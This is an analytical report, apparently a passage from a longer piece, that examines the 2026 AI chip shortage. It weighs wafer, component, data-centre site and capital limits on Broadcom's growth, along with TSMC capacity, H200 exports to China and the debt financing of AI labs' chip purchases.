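University researchers have fewer options. They can't pass higher rents on to customers, and many depend on public funds. For fiscal 2026, Congress approved $30 million for the National AI Research Resource, which gives American researchers access to computing power. That money buys less computing as rents rise. CNAS calculates that companies were investing about $23,000 in AI for every dollar of this funding, though the comparison excludes other public research money.

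### Work for Samsung and Intel

Customers that can't get enough from TSMC have begun to look elsewhere. Chen (2026), in *TSMC's AI bottleneck spills demand across the semiconductor supply chain*, reported in July that the shortage was pushing work to other foundries, packaging and testing companies, and factories outside Taiwan. Mujtaba (2026), in *TSMC Is Pouring $56 Billion Into New Fabs*, writes that Tesla is using both TSMC and Samsung for its next AI chips and working with Intel on a plan for its own large chip factory. He adds that Samsung's foundry had seen a big increase in interested customers, though the company was concentrating on memory.

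The evidence for Intel is weaker. Mujtaba calls it a rumour that Intel would win major customers for its 14A process by the end of 2026. Many investors expected Intel to attract customers through its EMIB packaging first. *TSMC earnings*, a note by the investment research firm Morningstar, calls these investors' worries about TSMC's market share overblown because TSMC is quickly expanding its own packaging.

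Customers can move packaging to another company more easily than dies, which they would have to redesign for that company's process. Long-term agreements may further slow moves away from TSMC. A designer that has to buy a minimum number of TSMC wafers through 2028 can send a rival only the orders above that minimum. The shortage gives Samsung and Intel a chance to win orders, but the contracts that customers signed because of it reduce how many are available.

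### The argument over chips for China

On 13 January 2026 the US Commerce Department issued a rule that let American companies sell Nvidia's H200 and similar AI chips to China. A tariff announced the next day in effect gave the government a quarter of the revenue from those sales (CNAS, *Unpacking the H200 Export Policy*, 2026). If Nvidia absorbs the whole tariff, it has to charge a third more for an H200 in China than in the United States to keep the same amount per chip.

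CNAS argued in May that these sales take chips from American companies and their allies. The H200 is an older product, but it needs scarce wafers, HBM and packaging. The rule requires exporters to certify that their sales do not divert capacity from the American market, and CNAS doubts that anyone could credibly do so. It points out that when uncertainty over the rules held up H200 sales in March, Nvidia moved the TSMC capacity to its new Vera Rubin chips, which American companies had ordered.

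That is good evidence of a trade-off, but it does not mean that each exported chip leaves one fewer for American buyers. TSMC makes the H200 on its N5 family and Rubin on N3, and it can't exchange the wafers one for one. Amkor's work on H200s for China also reduces the load on TSMC's packaging lines. The two chips use different generations of HBM, although memory makers can shift production between generations. How many Rubins each H200 displaces depends on which input is scarcest at the time.

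The high rents for H100s suggest that American companies still want older chips, including the H200, which is an improved version of the H100. This weakens the argument a defender of the sales could make that American companies don't want those chips.

Supporters of limited sales more often argue that China will develop its own chips more slowly if its companies depend on American ones. CNAS replies that the Chinese government is already spending billions on domestic production and that buying American chips does not tie a company to them for long. Kyle Chan agreed in testimony to the House committee on competition with China that the country was aggressively pursuing self-sufficiency in chips. He linked this to American export controls, which gives some support to the argument for limited sales.

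In *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026), the British think tank Chatham House questions what the controls achieve. It accepts that they limit Chinese companies' computing power, but says the Chinese developer DeepSeek still released a strong model at a far lower cost than its American competitors. It attributes this to better memory management and artificially generated training data.

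These objections are about how the controls affect China. They don't address the claim that exports leave fewer chips for American buyers, which could be true even if the controls did nothing to slow Chinese AI.

The supply argument has a different weakness, because a chip sold to an ally uses as much scarce capacity as one sold to China. CNAS still wants the United States to export more to its allies. It says most of those chips go to data centres that American companies are building abroad, so American developers can still use them. For chips that go to foreign companies, the case for favouring allies depends on security rather than the shortage.

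## Whether the warning held: Broadcom's sales and the other limits on growth

Broadcom's quarterly revenue from AI chips doubled between the start of February and the start of August 2026, the half-year in which Ramachandran gave his warning. If there was a shortage, it did not make sales fall, so better evidence comes from what Broadcom told investors about its supply and whether its customers first ran out of chips, data-centre sites or money.

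### Broadcom's statements from March to October

| Date | Hock Tan on Broadcom's own supply | Outlook for AI chip revenue |
|---|---|---|
| 4 March | Wafers, memory and substrates secured for 2026 through 2028 | Over $100 billion in fiscal 2027 |
| 3 June | Wafers and memory secured for 2026 and 2027, still working on 2028 and 2029 | $56 billion in fiscal 2026, over $100 billion in 2027 |
| 2 September | Enough secured for the 2027 and 2028 outlook, but demand for 2027 is higher | $58 billion, $115 billion and $230 billion in fiscal 2026, 2027 and 2028 |
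| 12 October | Wafer and memory shortages being overcome, capital the biggest constraint | No new figures |

BTW Media's *broadcom and tsmc flag ai chip supply pressure* points out that Tan's statement of 4 March does not contradict Ramachandran's warning, because Broadcom had reserved its share of a scarce supply. Tan's own statements are harder to reconcile with each other.

In June an analyst asked Tan about extra wafers and HBM. He replied that Broadcom was "very comfortable" about 2026 and 2027 but was still working on 2028 and 2029, according to MarketBeat's *Broadcom Q2 2026 Earnings Call Transcript*. Three months earlier he had said supply for 2028 was secure. The most likely explanation is that customers' plans had outgrown the supply Broadcom had secured by March. On the June call he said that Anthropic and OpenAI wanted far more capacity than Broadcom had expected about six months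 before.

His statements on substrates also changed. In March he listed substrates among the parts he called secure through 2028, but in September he said problems with them were the reason for the Singapore plant.

In September, Tan said Broadcom had "line of sight" to $230 billion of AI revenue in fiscal 2028. In the next sentence of StatementDog's transcript, he said "we have secured the supply to meet this outlook", so quoting only "line of sight" understates his claim.

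Even so, "secured" meant only that Broadcom had enough supply for its own forecast, which was less than its customers wanted. Tan explained that Broadcom had based the outlook partly on the wafers, substrates and HBM it could get, so its supply was bound to cover the forecast. He also said that demand for 2027 exceeded the $115 billion and that Broadcom would "work to improve supply".

Broadcom's contracts make the claim about 2028 plausible. By 3 May it had signed commitments that included $72.9 billion for that fiscal year. In the quarter to August its semiconductor costs were about 33 per cent of semiconductor revenue, and at that rate $230 billion of sales would cost about $76 billion. The true cost is probably higher, because accelerators earn a lower margin than Broadcom's other chips. This suggests that Broadcom had most, but not all, of what it needed under contract by May, which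 also fits what Tan said in June.

On 12 October Hock Tan joined Intel's chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, on a panel in Singapore. KSL, which carried Reuters' short summary, reports Hock Tan as saying that capital "will be" the biggest constraint facing Broadcom. *Intel, Broadcom CEOs flag AI industry challenges at financial event* (Deutscher, 2026) instead quotes him as saying that it "might be" the biggest constraint, and applies this to the whole AI sector. It also reports that he expected the chip shortage to ease by 2028 or 2029. A company can be "overcoming" a shortage that is expected to last another two years, so the word does not mean that the shortage had ended.

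### Sales in fiscal 2026

The last row is Broadcom's forecast, since it does not report that quarter until 9 December.

| Fiscal quarter | Ended | AI chip revenue | Growth from previous quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 February | $8.4 billion | – |
| Second | 3 May | $10.8 billion | 29% |
| Third | 2 August | $16.7 billion | 54% |
| Fourth (forecast) | 1 November | $21.7 billion | 30% |

Broadcom's third-quarter revenue was $0.7 billion above the $16.0 billion it had forecast in June. If TSMC or another supplier had failed to deliver what Broadcom was counting on, revenue would probably have fallen below the forecast. The results are good evidence that the shortage did not disrupt Broadcom's plans for 2026, but they don't show how much more it could have sold without the shortage.

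The outlook implies that growth in AI revenue will slow in fiscal 2027 and pick up in fiscal 2028. From the first to the fourth quarter of fiscal 2026, AI revenue rises by an average of 37 per cent a quarter. The fourth-quarter forecast already amounts to $87 billion a year, so revenue has to grow by only about 12 per cent a quarter to reach $115 billion in fiscal 2027. To reach $230 billion in fiscal 2028, it has to grow by about 23 per cent a quarter.

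A supply limit would produce this pattern if it held sales back in 2027 and eased in 2028, when TSMC expects significant new capacity. Caution in Broadcom's outlook might also produce it. Tan said on the September call that Broadcom tries to be conservative, and complained that analysts always raise whatever number he gives them. But he also said that demand for 2027 was above the outlook, which suggests that supply is at least part of the explanation.

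### How sales can triple during a shortage

Broadcom's AI revenue in the third quarter was 3.2 times that of a year earlier. A capacity limit at TSMC allows this because it restricts the total number of wafers, and one customer's share of the total can still grow. A chip designer's revenue is

revenue = W × s × r,

where W is the number of wafers the foundry makes, s is the designer's share of them and r is the designer's revenue per wafer. The table gives an example with invented numbers.

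| | Year 1 | Year 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Wafers all customers want | 1,000,000 | 1,600,000 |
| Wafers the foundry makes (W) | 1,000,000 | 1,250,000 |
| Designer's share (s) | 8% | 16% |
| Designer's wafers | 80,000 | 200,000 |
| Revenue per wafer (r) | $100,000 | $120,000 |
| Designer's revenue | $8 billion | $24 billion |

The designer's revenue triples even though the foundry's output rises by only a quarter and its customers are short of 350,000 wafers. The designer had reserved its wafers early, and it sells more memory with each chip, which raises its revenue per wafer. Some of Broadcom's growth also comes from reselling memory.

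The designer in the example may also be short of wafers. If it wanted 240,000 in the second year, its revenue could have grown 3.6-fold had it received them all. Its accounts would still show record sales, and the shortage would appear only in its unfilled orders.

TSMC expected its revenue to rise by 44 per cent in 2026, while Broadcom expected its AI chip revenue to rise by 186 per cent. Broadcom's share of TSMC's advanced wafers must therefore have risen considerably, unless almost all of Broadcom's extra revenue came from memory and higher prices.

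### Signs of each constraint

Four inputs could have set the limit on Broadcom's sales. Each would leave different traces.

| Constraint | What one would expect to see |
|---|---|
| Wafers | TSMC's lines are full and designers can't fill all their orders, while memory, substrates and data centres wait for chips |
| Other components | Dies pile up unfinished, and suppliers of the missing part raise prices sharply |
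| Data-centre sites with power | Finished chips pile up in storage, or customers postpone deliveries |
| Capital | Customers with a site and a delivery date cancel orders or pay late, and lenders demand higher interest or guarantees |

High rents for AI chips do not help to choose between them, because any of the four would keep working accelerators scarce.

### Wafers and other components

The evidence that wafers were in short supply is strong. In October TSMC still estimated that demand exceeded supply, even after discounting customers' requests, and it had already turned down requests for more capacity from both Nvidia and Broadcom. On Broadcom's September call, Vivek Arya of Bank of America noted that Google still said it was short of supply. Google is Broadcom's longest-standing accelerator customer, so Broadcom's secure supply had not given Google all the chips it wanted.

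However, Millward quotes Tan as saying on that call, "We can ship significantly more", which seems to suggest that Broadcom had spare chips. In StatementDog's transcript the sentence begins "And yeah, demand", so Tan may have meant only that demand would support higher sales. This reading fits better with his promise to improve supply.

In the quarter to May, customers ordered more than $30 billion of AI chips from Broadcom, which shipped $10.8 billion. That gap is weaker evidence of a chip shortage than it looks. Many of the orders were for later years, and Tan said customers were ordering early largely because power and buildings take so long to prepare.

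Chips were also scarce outside TSMC. Intel makes many of its processors, which AI agents use to run their tools, in its own factories. According to Deutscher, the company said in September that it could meet only half of its orders.

If shortages of other components were limiting growth, the clearest sign would be a build-up of unfinished chips. Broadcom's inventory of partly finished goods rose by 41 per cent between November 2025 and May 2026, while its quarterly AI revenue rose by about two-thirds, so dies do not seem to have piled up there waiting for memory or substrates. However, some may have waited at TSMC before Broadcom recorded them as inventory.

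A shortage of lasers, transceiver boards or 3-nanometre DSPs could have held back Broadcom's networking business, which includes Ramachandran's own products. Networking revenue rose only from about $4.3 billion in the second quarter to $4.5 billion in the third, while accelerator revenue nearly doubled, from about $6.5 billion to $12.2 billion. Networking's share of AI revenue fell from almost 40 per cent to 27 per cent.

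Tan had already offered a different explanation in June, when he called 40 per cent a peak and expected the share to settle near 30 per cent as accelerator sales grew. Large customers also take delivery unevenly, so one flat quarter is weak evidence of a shortage.

Tan told analysts in September that demand for lasers was fast outgrowing the industry's supply. Charlie Kawwas, who runs the chip business, said Broadcom was more than tripling its laser factories year on year in the United States and Singapore, and would add more over the following two years. Broadcom expected its capital spending to rise from $0.5 billion in the third quarter to $1.4 billion in the fourth, partly for lasers and substrates. This budget is a poor guide to which part was scarcest, because Broadcom can build more laser lines to ease a shortage but cannot build a leading-edge fab.

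### Sites with power, and the customers' gigawatt plans

Broadcom's customers describe their orders in gigawatts of data-centre capacity. These are the plans that Tan gave in September:

| Customer | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 1 GW | 5 GW | Another 10 GW |
| OpenAI | First chips shipped | 1.3 GW | Over 5 GW |
| Meta | First volume shipments | 3 GW in total through 2028 | Included in the 3 GW |
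| Google | No gigawatt figure | Tens of billions of dollars of TPUs a year | Tens of billions of dollars of TPUs a year |

Broadcom has two more accelerator customers, which it has not named. By June they had ordered $6 billion of chips. Stacy Rasgon, an analyst at Bernstein, added up the plans for all six and got roughly 10 gigawatts for 2027 and 20 for 2028. Tan accepted the total but said he did not expect all 30 gigawatts to enter service within the two fiscal years. (The transcript has him saying that Broadcom "won't" ship $350 billion of AI chips in that time, which is almost certainly a slip for "will".)

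A customer needs land, a power connection and a finished building (the "shell") before it can use the chips. Tan said these determine when the capacity enters service. Broadcom therefore checks each customer's sites before it counts an order in its outlook.

The plans imply far more revenue than the outlook does. Tan put Broadcom's revenue at $20 billion to $30 billion per gigawatt, so 30 gigawatts would bring in $600 billion to $900 billion. The outlook for the two years totals $345 billion, which corresponds to 12 to 17 gigawatts, although Tan described the likely deployment as only "somewhat less" than 30.

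Part of the gap may be timing, since Broadcom's fiscal 2028 ends around the start of November and some of that year's sites will open later. His revenue range may also be too high for the chips Broadcom is selling now. In June an analyst recalled Broadcom's earlier figure of $15 billion to $20 billion per gigawatt, at which the outlook would equal 17 to 23 gigawatts. Dividing the outlook by 30 gigawatts, as Rasgon did, gives $11 billion to $12 billion per gigawatt. These figures cannot all be right, and the difference is too large for missing sites alone to explain.

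Broadcom's inventory covered fewer days of sales in August than in May, so chips were leaving the company faster than before. If sites had been the main limit in 2026, finished chips should have piled up, though they may have been waiting in customers' warehouses. In the headline of a 7 October article, listed with 李 in *博通CEO：许多AI投资者如同赌场赌徒，AI发展最大制约因素是资本*, Wallstreetcn warned of installed racks in the United States that have no electricity. Such cases may be real, but the headline doesn't show how common they were.

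Site shortages seem to affect Broadcom's sales mainly from 2027, when its customers plan to add ten times as many gigawatts as Anthropic planned for 2026. 李 reports that Tan expected the power shortage to ease as new infrastructure opens.

### How Broadcom helps its customers pay

Capital became a concern because Anthropic and OpenAI, two of Broadcom's largest customers, cannot pay for their plans out of their own income. They account for about 21 of the 30 gigawatts planned for 2027 and 2028. Tan said in September that the other four customers could fund themselves.

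Broadcom's June deal with Apollo and Blackstone was the first under the AI XPV platform, a financing programme. Telecompaper's *Broadcom attracts USD 35 billion funding* says Apollo leads it and Blackstone's credit and insurance business backs it. The platform's target of more than 20 gigawatts by the end of 2028 is close to the total capacity that Anthropic and OpenAI plan to install with Broadcom's chips by then.

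The first deal pays for one gigawatt of TPUs for Anthropic. A company created for the purpose borrows money, buys the chips and leases them to Anthropic, then repays its lenders from the rent. 董 (2026), in *标杆“芯片融资”交易*, citing Bloomberg, gives the terms:

| Source of money | Amount | Interest | Does Broadcom back it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Senior debt sold to banks | $6 billion | US government bond yield plus 1 percentage point | Yes |
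| Senior debt sold to insurers and other investors | $24 billion | 5.75% | Yes |
| Junior debt | $4.5 billion | 8.5% | No |
| Equity from a unit of Apollo | $0.8 billion | – | No |

If Anthropic stops paying rent for a certain time, the leasing company sells the chips. If the leasing company still owes $20 billion of senior debt and the chips sell for $12 billion, Broadcom has to pay the senior lenders the remaining $8 billion, and the junior lenders get nothing from the sale. The senior debt costs 2.75 percentage points less than the junior debt because Broadcom backs it and because the senior lenders are repaid first.

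Broadcom cannot easily repeat this guarantee for the whole programme. Its maximum exposure on the first gigawatt was about $29 billion, so the same terms for 20 gigawatts would expose it to up to $580 billion, about 24 times its cash in August. Amie Thuener, the finance chief, declined to give a maximum for later deals, but said each would have its own terms and Broadcom might not take part in some. She called the guarantees low risk, saying that the AI labs are becoming more profitable and the chips hold their value. Lenders seem less sure, since they needed Broadcom's backing to accept 5.75 per cent.

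### Whether capital was already the limit

Tan's October warning came as borrowing was getting more expensive. 金融界's *英特尔、博通CEO警告算力基础设施需求仍将超过供应，资金获取能力或成AI热潮主要制约* (2026) explains that higher bond yields raise the cost of building data centres and buying chips, and that these projects may take years to pay off.

Interest rates alone have a fairly small effect on a deal like Anthropic's, and how long the chips stay useful matters more. If rent has to repay $34.5 billion of debt over five years at 6 per cent interest, the yearly payment is $8.2 billion. At 8.5 per cent it is $8.8 billion, or 7 per cent more. If lenders keep the rate at 6 per cent but want repayment in four years because they expect the chips to age faster, the payment is $10.0 billion, or 22 per cent more than under the five-year loan at the same rate.

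The customer's revenue matters even more. Tan said in September that an AI lab could earn $30 billion a year from each gigawatt. The $8.2 billion payment would take 27 per cent of that, leaving plenty for electricity, staff and research. If the lab earned only $10 billion, the payment would take 82 per cent.

In October Tan was more doubtful about the labs' income. 李 reports that Tan said OpenAI's annualised revenue had reached $50 billion in September, but that the company was still losing money because of the cost of training models. Deutscher reports that Tan also said a sizable part of the labs' business revenue came from pilot projects. Companies that get nothing useful from a trial may stop paying. Anthropic's position looked better, as Deutscher cites a Financial Times report that its gross margin was above 80 per cent before training costs and payments to sales partners, and that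 it was on course for a second quarter of adjusted operating profit.

Investors were still willing to lend very large sums in 2026, though on conditions. In August, *Broadcom reportedly seeking up to $100B in debt financing* (Deutscher, 2026) described plans for another chip deal. By October, according to *英特尔和博通CEO同日警告：资本已成AI最大瓶颈，ROI比芯片更短缺* (龙), Broadcom was seeking more than $50 billion from Apollo, Blackstone and others for OpenAI's chips, and hoped for a preliminary agreement by the end of the year. According to the headline of a related article, banks had begun to sell $42 billion of senior debt with Broadcom's backing, but $18 billion of junior debt had to wait for Anthropic's stock market listing.

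That difference is the best evidence of a capital limit, because it suggests that lenders would accept Broadcom's credit before Anthropic's. Equity investors had been more willing to fund Anthropic. In May the company raised $65 billion at a valuation of $965 billion, 董 reports.

Other companies had mixed success raising money. Intel raised about $20 billion by selling shares in August, more than the $15 billion it had planned. The Australian data-centre company Firmus Grid withdrew its listing shortly before the Singapore panel, despite Nvidia's support. 李 treats this as a sign that investors were becoming more selective.

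Broadcom's accounts show little strain on its customers. Unpaid customer bills equaled 36 days of revenue in November 2025 and 42 days in August 2026. Customers short of money would raise this number by paying later, but fast growth would also raise it, because more of a quarter's sales then fall near its end. The number also includes software customers, so it is only a rough check.

At $35 billion per gigawatt, Anthropic's and OpenAI's plans through 2028 would cost about $780 billion. The first deal, the $60 billion of debt in the October headline and the $50 billion for OpenAI total $145 billion, enough for about four of the 22 planned gigawatts. The labs can also use revenue and share sales, but most of the money had yet to be found.

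### Which limit applied when

In October, Tan said that demand for computing would exceed supply until 2029 or even 2030, and also that capital might be the biggest constraint. A shortage of wafers and a lack of capital cannot limit the same sales at the same time, because customers who could not raise the money would order fewer chips, leaving TSMC with wafers to spare. His statements are consistent only if "demand" includes chips that customers want but can't pay for, or if he expected capital to become the limit later.

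His dates support the second reading. He expected the wafer shortage to end in 2028 or 2029 and the wider computing shortage to last up to a year or two longer. After the wafer shortage ended, something else would have to be limiting computing, most obviously sites or capital.

The evidence points to chip supply, meaning wafers, packaging, memory and substrates, as the limit on growth in 2026. Customers had money and wanted more accelerators than Broadcom and its competitors could supply. This supports Ramachandran's warning about the industry, even though Broadcom met its own forecasts. Chip supply will probably remain the limit for much of 2027, because demand for Broadcom's products exceeds its outlook and Tan proposed finding more supply to meet it. Some of those chips will start work only when data center sites are ready. Broadcom says it has enough supply to double its sales again in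 2028, so a shortage of sites or money could more easily keep it from reaching its outlook that year.

Much of this evidence comes from people who benefit if others believe it. Broadcom benefits from saying that demand is enormous, because customers then order early and investors value the company more highly. It also benefits from saying that its own supply is secure, because customers may otherwise go to Nvidia. A shortage of sites or capital is also a convenient explanation for any future delay, because Broadcom would not be at fault.

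Tan also had a reason to talk about capital in October, when Broadcom was seeking more than $50 billion from investors. But at the same event he compared many AI investors to gamblers in a casino, which was unlikely to attract their money. Broadcom's shares fell by 1.9 per cent that day, 龙 reports, and the warning is more believable because it hurt the share price.

Broadcom's actions are better evidence than its statements. It signed $128.1 billion of purchase commitments, guaranteed a customer's debt and began building its own substrate plant. It would be unlikely to do all this if it doubted the demand or could easily get supply. The results due on 9 December will provide another check. If inventory has grown much faster than sales, customers may lack sites for their chips. A jump in unpaid customer bills would suggest that customers are short of money.
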